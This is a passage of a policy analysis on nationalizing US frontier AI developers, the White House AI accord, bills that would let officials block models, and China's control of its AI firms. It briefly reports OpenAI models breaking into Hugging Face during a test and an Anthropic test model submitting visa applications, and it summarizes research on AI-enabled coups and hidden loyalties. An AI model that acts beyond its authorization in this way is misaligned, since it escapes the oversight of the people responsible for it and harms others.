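| 5 percent | $123 billion | $143 billion |
| 50 percent | $1.23 trillion | $1.43 trillion |
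| 100 percent | $2.45 trillion | $2.85 trillion |

Buying both companies outright would cost, by a rough estimate, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. The Paypers put Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, and $1.8 trillion counting all the shares that employees and others could still receive. A court would have to decide which of those potential shares the government must pay for.

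Buying two companies would not give the government every frontier model. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, so Congress would have to buy those parent companies or split off their AI divisions.

Taking only a copy of a model's weights could cost the government much less than nationalizing the company. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so the company could still claim compensation. But it would keep its own copy and its customers, so its loss might be far smaller than its market value. The military could run the copied model, but the government would not gain the staff to build a successor.

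### The arguments for state ownership

Supporters of nationalization often begin with security. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cites Anthropic researchers who think their own industry might kill everyone. If they are even partly right, it is strange to let companies that profit from AI development decide whether it continues. Governments do not let private firms own nuclear weapons, whatever safety promises the firms make.

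Ackerman weakens this case by overstating some of his evidence. He writes that Anthropic thinks a model should be permitted to kill up to 50 people. His basis is a bill the company supports, which would let regulators block a release only when the risk exceeds that number. But setting a threshold for one emergency power does not make deaths below it legal. His better point is that outsiders cannot see into the companies and so cannot tell whether their warnings are sincere. Even so, the government does not need to own a company to send in inspectors or, as the June export order showed, to take a model offline.

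The argument about accountability concerns the companies' incentives. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to protect the world from reckless corporate development. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue that market pressures turned both into the kind of company their founders had feared. Safety promises that depend on the founders' good intentions may not survive competition, let alone a stock market listing that makes the company answer to millions of shareholders.

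Their title makes nationalization conditional on the companies failing in the market, and they had earlier rejected Senator Sanders's plan. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier explains that they share the senator's worry about concentrated wealth and power but reached "a vastly different conclusion" about the remedy. Buying the companies after they fail would also cost much less.

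Sanders argues that the public should share in AI companies' profits because the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict huge job losses can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. These are good arguments for redistributing money, but the government could also do that through taxes. It already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, which gives it a larger share of them than a 5 percent stake would. One advantage of a stake over this tax is that it gains value while a company is growing quickly but reporting little profit.

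Some socialists doubt that public ownership would achieve much. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labor and that public ownership would not change this. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) supports public ownership but warns that elites could keep control of a state-owned company. This objection could also be made to the Sanders commission, because the president would nominate all seven members. Its independence would depend largely on the Senate and on whether a president could fire members who disagreed with him.

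### The arguments against it

The most serious objection is that nationalization could give a president too much power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power normally need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader with enough capable AI systems could replace many of them. The paper warns in particular about systems loyal to one person, loyalties hidden in a model during training, and a small group's exclusive access to the best models.

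A single state-owned developer would make exclusive access much more likely. Supporters of nationalization reply that a chief executive could abuse the same systems and that voters cannot remove him. The paper also treats company leaders as a danger. But a president already commands the army and the police, and independent developers that can refuse him are one of the remaining checks on his power. The Pentagon dispute lends some support to this concern, since a federal judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and there would have been no independent company to bring the lawsuit if the government had owned Anthropic.

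The paper recommends sharing access among several institutions, auditing models for hidden loyalties and requiring models to obey the law. Congress could write these rules into a nationalization statute. It could instead impose them on private developers, in which case no single owner would control every frontier model.

A more familiar objection is that nationalization would reduce competition. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. He expects nationalization to bring licensing and lengthy reviews that would discourage newcomers, and warns of political favoritism. His argument is strong against a state monopoly but applies less to a public developer that competes with private ones. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim's model for such a developer is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation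 that produces electricity while private utilities supply most of the country.

Nationalization could also drive away the people who build the models. Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, while the standard federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. A secret government project would also struggle to employ foreign researchers, who usually cannot get security clearances. The government has partly solved the pay problem at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that it owns and a contractor runs. But AI researchers can easily go to a competitor or move abroad, while nuclear physicists had few other places to work on bombs.

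#### Owner and regulator at once

Partial ownership would avoid many of these problems but could distort the government's judgment. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. If the public fund had owned 5 percent of Anthropic when officials were considering an order like the one in June, and the order had cut the company's value by a tenth, the fund would have lost $8 billion. Every household expecting a payment from the fund would then have had a reason to complain.

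A public fund that held shares only in the current leading developers would give officials a reason to protect those companies from new competitors. Altman's plan would have this flaw even though it would treat the largest developers alike. Defenders of public stakes can reply that the government already profits through taxes when companies grow, but the corporate tax applies to every profitable company, so it gives officials little reason to prefer one company to another.

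The government already has a similar conflict with Nvidia, because it earns money whenever it lets the company sell certain chips to China. An official who refuses a license for security reasons also gives up government revenue. Trump also has a personal conflict, because he holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that he does not direct them.

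A stake could also draw taxpayers into a rescue. Fortune (2026) called public stakes in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description doesn't quite fit Altman's plan, because donated shares would bring the company no cash. But if the company later ran short of money, the government might want to rescue it to protect its own investment. onvista puts OpenAI's payment commitments through 2030 at $750 billion, and estimates that the company would take in $746 billion over that period if revenue grew 40 percent a year. If revenue grew more slowly, a government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would find it harder to let the company fail.

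A golden share would avoid most of the financial conflict, since its holder gains nothing when the stock rises. Kim mentions proposals for golden shares that would let governments intervene when a company threatens public safety, and others for nonvoting shares that would pay citizens part of the profits. Congress could adopt both, giving the veto to one body and the nonvoting shares to a separate fund. The veto would still need a narrow list of grounds and court review, because an official who can block a release for any reason can also demand favors for allowing it.

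## The White House accord and proposals for a power to block models

Congress could pass a law letting a regulator veto a model's release, so the government would not need a golden share to have that power. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Six companies have instead promised President Trump that they will monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for binding rules, and two House bills would let federal officials shut a model down.

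### What the accord commits companies to do

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, are not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

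- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all these reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

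The accord covers training as well as release. This matters because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The auditors' reports go to the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires a company to show a report to the government or the public, or to withhold a model that fails. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method. One company's auditor could spend weeks trying to make a model attack a network while another's could just review the company's own results, and both companies could claim to have met the commitment. The signatories did agree to meet and establish common standards, which could narrow such differences.

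### How a voluntary promise might still bind

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A company that breaks its promise could still face legal action under existing laws. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that regulators or private parties could sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a public company's conduct made its public commitment materially misleading. Anthropic became subject to the SEC risk when it listed its shares in November. Such cases would be hard to win on the accord's wording alone,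 because a court would have to decide whether a company's controls were "robust".

The accord may also affect companies that did not sign it. It says that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should have these controls. Arnold & Porter expects that customers could write the commitments into contracts and courts or insurers could come to treat them as the ordinary standard of care. The signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

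### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

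The force adopted its charter on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It then had 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan describes the report separately from the 120-day period, so it may have a different deadline.

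Clayton, who chairs the force, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run its working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

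No published account describes the force as having the power to fine a company or stop a release, and participants did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders do have powers in their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC can bring cases over deceptive practices, so it could sue a company that broke its promises. Michael's role is more awkward because he wrote the memo calling Anthropic a hostile party, and the company is now supposed to report its failures through a system he designs. A developer might reasonably worry that the Pentagon would use such a report in a contract dispute.

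### The deadlines set on December 3

Administration officials met with the six signatories on December 3 and set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's account of what the companies agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
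| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to enforce indirectly, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin by helping to write the standards they later check companies against. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and the promise about the board committee is only an aim.

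### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from the law

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Mandatory rules don't have to include a power to block models. The plan OpenAI published in June would have created an outside evaluator that could not stop a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute added that policymakers would have to build much of what the plan needed to work.

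OpenAI's position may still change. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that the company's leaders intended to settle it within a year. It also reports that Altman described several possible forms of oversight to employees, including an international agency modeled on the one for nuclear energy, and complained that few proposals for limiting the speed of AI development were viable.

Since June 10, Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or an authorized private organization. The government could block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks. At the same time, Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework that recommended protections such as prompt court review and equal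 treatment of comparable models. Two days later, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline without any of the recommended protections.

On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement, and control of the overall pace of development. He wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as public releases, through a defined administrative process. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he fears authoritarian states would take the lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

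Extending the power to internal use follows from his concern about self-improvement. A developer could use a model to design its successor without selling either one, and a regulator that examined only finished products would learn of the danger too late. But supervising internal work is far more intrusive than testing a product, because officials would need to know about training runs and research plans, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They would also have to judge the danger of an unfinished model.

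### Bills that would create a blocking power

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23 with two more members from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would therefore already cover the internal work that Amodei wants included.

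The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could not avoid the bill's deadlines and hearing by citing such a risk in an export order, but could still try to describe the danger differently, for example as a risk that a foreign military would use the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Accounts differ on when the department could act. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a model that "causes" catastrophic harm, while an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office describes systems that "could cause" it, which would let officials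 act before a first catastrophe.

Both House bills let companies release a model unless an official intervenes. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would reverse this. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying with an Energy Department evaluation program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Slow officials could therefore let a dangerous model reach the public under the House bills, or delay a safe one under the Senate bill.

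None of these bills had become law by the midterm elections. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. At the start of December, lawmakers were still revising the main frontier AI bill. Like the Sanders bill, these bills will lapse in early January unless they pass first. The new Democratic majorities would then need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto, to enact a replacement.

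State law is one likely point of conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as auditing and incident reporting, and it targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as its own framework.

### What the power would have to specify

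A law that only allowed officials to block dangerous models would leave them to settle nearly everything in dispute during 2026. The law would also need to specify which models it covers, how dangerous a model must be to be blocked, who decides, how long a block lasts, what evidence it requires, what stays secret and how a developer can appeal. Anthropic's June framework and the FRONTIER Act answer these questions differently.

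| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act's emergency orders |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^25 operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Over 10^26 operations, from a developer of any size |
| Risk threshold | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, despite safeguards, in one of four areas | Present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage |
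| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | The commerce secretary |
| Time limit | A "set period" for emergency measures | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew |
| Evidence | An outside evaluation that finds a serious risk, or the lack of an adequate evaluation | A written finding, which the secretary must defend at a hearing |
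| Secrecy | Public reports may leave out trade secrets and security details but must note what kind of material is missing | The order must state its basis; Congress gets a copy |
| Appeal | Expedited court review | An administrative hearing, then the federal district court in Washington and the D.C. Circuit |

The four areas in Anthropic's framework are biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

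Counting computing operations is simple, but it measures danger poorly. Anthropic expects that developers may need less computing to train a dangerous model as methods improve, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a more efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could eventually be as dangerous as the models the law covers and still fall outside it.

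### One blocked release, step by step

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and a large developer plans to release a model on March 15. The act applies because the developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer earned $20 billion over the past three years and spent $15 billion on AI, so it falls in the act's highest tier and must retain a federally licensed evaluator.

On March 1 the evaluator concludes that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, that the help it gives is not publicly available, and that users can get around the safeguards. The evaluator must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, by March 4. The developer could object that the danger is not "impending" while the model is only on the developer's own servers. The secretary could answer that the danger is impending because the release is two weeks away.

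Because there is still time before the release, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer adds a filter, but government testers still get past it. On March 12 the secretary issues a provisional order that stops the release and limits internal use to safety staff. The order must state what would end it, such as a filter that withstands an agreed set of attacks.

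The provisional order expires on April 26. To continue the block, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last until July 25. The two orders together would keep the model off the market for 135 days. The secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding, but the bill summary gives no limit on the number of renewals.

At the hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, so the developer would not have to prove that its model is safe. Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish, so the secretary could publicly name the kind of risk and the safeguard that failed, but give the prompts and the virus's identity only to the developer and the judge. Outsiders would then know more than they did in June, when the Commerce Department neither published nor explained its order.

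Court review might come too late to help the developer. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear Anthropic's petition against the Pentagon quickly but still took 200 days to decide it, so a final order under the bill could expire before the court ruled on it. The bill would be fairer if it also gave the court a deadline.

A developer that released the model anyway would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's daily revenue in May, so the largest developers could afford it for a while. The bill's criminal penalties for willful violations would deter executives more.

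If the evaluator finds the model acceptable and only the government's testers see a danger, the commerce secretary could still act under the FRONTIER Act. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or biased, or had too little time or access. It could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. This rule would protect developers from political attacks, but it would also give them a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognizes this problem and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

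As a further check, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. This power would also cover restrictions on open-weight models, whichever law the president used to impose them.

### Would such rules protect the largest developers?

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang object that this kind of regulation would mainly protect market leaders from competition, according to Inc. Russia. A fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. If testing and legal work cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 2 percent of a $1 billion one. A challenger could also lose its only major release of the year to a long review, while a leader kept earning money from older models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting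 strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Anthropic's thresholds would exclude nearly every startup. The FRONTIER Act's continuing outside assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its emergency orders could apply to a smaller company, but only if it had trained a very large model. These limits answer the objection for most newcomers, but not for a well-funded challenger that crosses a threshold just as it starts to compete with the leaders.

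Zuckerberg and Huang also have interests of their own, since Meta would have to follow the rules and Nvidia sells chips to companies racing to build larger models. Both their companies signed the accord's safety commitments, and Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step". The two men disagree with Amodei about whether officials should be able to enforce such commitments.

The present arrangement favors large developers too. The White House showed its unpublished August framework mostly to them, and six companies have agreed to write standards that others may have to meet. Public rules with clear size limits would probably protect large developers less than private meetings that exclude smaller competitors.

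### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up an organization called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three had not agreed on key issues, according to Inc. Russia, which cites The Information. It is therefore too early to know whether the body would only publish recommendations or also judge whether its members follow them.

Such a body could be useful even without legal power. The accord calls for common standards but leaves the companies to write them. Developers know more about testing their models than most agencies do, and they could update a test faster than Congress could amend a law.

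But developers that write their own standards can leave out the tests they expect to fail. A standard that requires expensive equipment or thousands of hours of testing could also keep out the competitors that Zuckerberg and Huang say they want to protect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would instead set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans through public rulemaking. Developers would have to take accepted industry methods into account in those plans but would not have the final say over the requirements.

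## China's control of its AI companies

Chinese developers must pass government tests before they can offer a chatbot to the public in China, while American developers are planning to write their own safety standards. Most of China's leading developers are private companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. The state directs them through permits, small ownership stakes, Communist Party committees, security laws, and limits on which technology and people may leave the country.

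### Registration before launch

China's main rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security" (quoted in Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A company that offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

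The assessment covers political content as well as safety. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. The Financial Times reported that year that CAC officials tested models themselves and that approval could take months. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

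The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model and use it internally without registering, so officials can use registration to block a domestic launch but not research.

### Shares, Party committees and security laws

The best-known Chinese golden share in an AI developer is at ByteDance, where an investor linked to the CAC bought 1 percent of one of the company's main Chinese subsidiaries in 2021 and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Another state-linked investor took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both subsidiaries run consumer media services, so the shares mainly help officials influence content. They are weak evidence that officials control the parent companies' AI models.

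State investment funds buy larger stakes, usually to support an industry. China set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025. That March, funds backed by several cities invested in the developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek, by contrast, started with money from High-Flyer, a private hedge fund.

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires companies to support the organization's activities. In a state-owned company, the organization discusses major decisions before managers make them. In a private company, its formal job is to promote Party policy and oversee compliance with the law. Its real influence probably depends on whether senior executives belong to it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they do.

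Two security laws let officials make more direct demands of companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security agencies seek data. An agency might use these laws to demand user records or even a model's weights, and a company would have little chance of resisting in court because the courts are under Party leadership. Neither law routinely requires companies to hand over new models.

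### Guidance on buying chips

Officials also influence which chips developers use, often without publishing an order. In July 2025 the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. That September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, but the CAC did not announce any such instruction.

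Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that in 2026 President Trump said Beijing was refusing to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". His remark is an American account of Chinese policy, not an official Chinese act. Domestic suppliers gained ground and held 41 percent of China's AI chip market, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. But US export controls also pushed buyers toward Chinese chips, so the figure does not measure the effect of Beijing's guidance.

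This guidance is meant to make developers independent, but it can hurt them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations and describes China as short of computing power compared with the United States. A developer short of computing power has a commercial reason to buy the best chips it can get.

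### The travel restrictions on DeepSeek and Alibaba staff

In March 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI executives to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed approval before any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to requests for comment.

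China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Extending them to employees of private companies was unusual. Some AI engineers had previously only had to report their plans.

Later, on September 15, China introduced travel rules that include exit bans on people deemed to endanger industrial or technological security, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules strengthen the legal basis for stopping an engineer at the border, but they do not confirm that DeepSeek's staff are on an approval list.

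Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list to grow, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The Bloomberg reports are consistent with one another and with the direction of the new rules, but they all rest on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the list or an individual approval decision.

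### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Official sources document the Manus case much better. Manus, a company founded by a Chinese team, makes an AI agent. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in 2025, the company moved to Singapore. Meta announced in December that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry announced on January 8, 2026 that it would assess the Manus acquisition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced that its security review office had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to revoke it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the decision in one sentence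 and gives no reasons for it.

#### The legal basis

The office acted under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021 and require investors to notify the government before taking control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Control can mean a majority of the shares or merely the ability to influence a company's management or technology (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). A review has three stages and can take up to 105 business days, or longer in special cases, and the office can order the parties to reverse a completed deal.

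Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, argues that these rules applied to Manus, a Singapore company, because regulators look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from, not just where it is registered. He infers that they worried about losing all three. Accounts differ on how much of Manus was still in China. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* says the company closed its Chinese offices in July 2025, while IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it. If those teams were still there, China's claim to jurisdiction would be easier to defend.

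#### The outcome

Five unnamed sources told Business Standard that officials had summoned two co-founders to Beijing in March and later barred them from leaving China. If so, officials could put pressure on the co-founders even though their company was outside China.

Someone briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning because a completed deal is hard to unwind, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta unwound the deal anyway. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut operational and data ties with Manus by June. The state forced the sale but did not take ownership of Manus, which became independent again on September 1 under its founders. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund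 and HSG, bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

Officials also reportedly require approval for American investment in Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. This claim, which IBTimes UK took from another news site, is less certain than the Manus order.

### Does the state get models first?

Registration lets Chinese regulators examine a public AI service before it launches. This is a form of early access, but testing a chatbot's answers for censorship does not by itself give them a model to use for intelligence or military work.

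No public evidence shows that China's armed forces regularly receive models before other users. Reuters reported in 2025 that military procurement documents referred to DeepSeek and that an anonymous US official accused the company of helping military and intelligence operations. Military units can download DeepSeek's published models like anyone else, so using them does not prove early access. The official alleged more direct help but gave no evidence that DeepSeek had supplied an unreleased model. A private arrangement remains possible, since Chinese military contracts are often secret and the registration rules do not cover nonpublic uses.

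### What happens once the weights are public

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published many of their best models for anyone to download. This has won them users abroad, but the state loses control of each version once it is published. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. A Chinese regulator could not have switched off the hackers' copies.

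The government can therefore control open weights only before their release, and in 2026 it prepared to do so. According to a Reuters report discussed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster read this as support for both aims, not a promise to keep releases unrestricted.

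#### The October proposal

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control catalogue. It would prohibit exports of six and require licenses to export the other 17. The licensed group includes the weights, source code and architecture of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

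ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, but four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second. The top-ten test could apply to smaller models, because the draft doesn't name an official ranking, and ranking high on one measure might be enough.

The treatment of models in the licensed group would depend on how they reach foreign users. The table is based on the ministry's explanation in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

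| How the model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app or programming interface | No export license |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic license, granted almost at once |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | License, which may be automatic |
| On other infrastructure abroad | Ordinary license |

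Unlike the US order against Anthropic in June, China's proposal would control the transfer of the model itself but not foreigners' use of a running model.

The licensing rules were still a draft in late November, but a requirement to register covered exports took effect on October 16. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the requirement also applies to exports already under way. It applies when a Chinese company transfers technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership. ChinaTalk observes that the foreign ownership condition would cover another case like Manus.

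Registration has not stopped open releases. A state-media account said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Even an automatic license would give officials a record of each release and a procedure they could later tighten. Thorbecke likewise argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is still allowing open models while showing that it could stop them.

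#### Developers become more cautious

Some companies are already limiting what they release. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect these choices to the October proposal, which would prohibit exporting certain tools for automated attacks.

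The proposal cannot explain all of this caution. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in August. By April, Alibaba had begun keeping a top model closed, apparently for business reasons, since a company can earn more from a model that customers must rent.

DeepSeek published its own policy on December 3. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company said it would keep releasing open weights but approve them separately from online services. A model might therefore be safe enough to run on DeepSeek's servers but not to publish. Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will compare it with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. The comparison with open models makes sense because publishing a model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one.

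### Are the companies arms of the state?

The claim is right that Chinese officials can compel a company in ways that are hard to resist, but it is less accurate about how companies behave when officials have not intervened. Manus left China without approval and sold itself to an American rival of Chinese developers. A company carrying out state policy would not have made a sale that the state needed to reverse.

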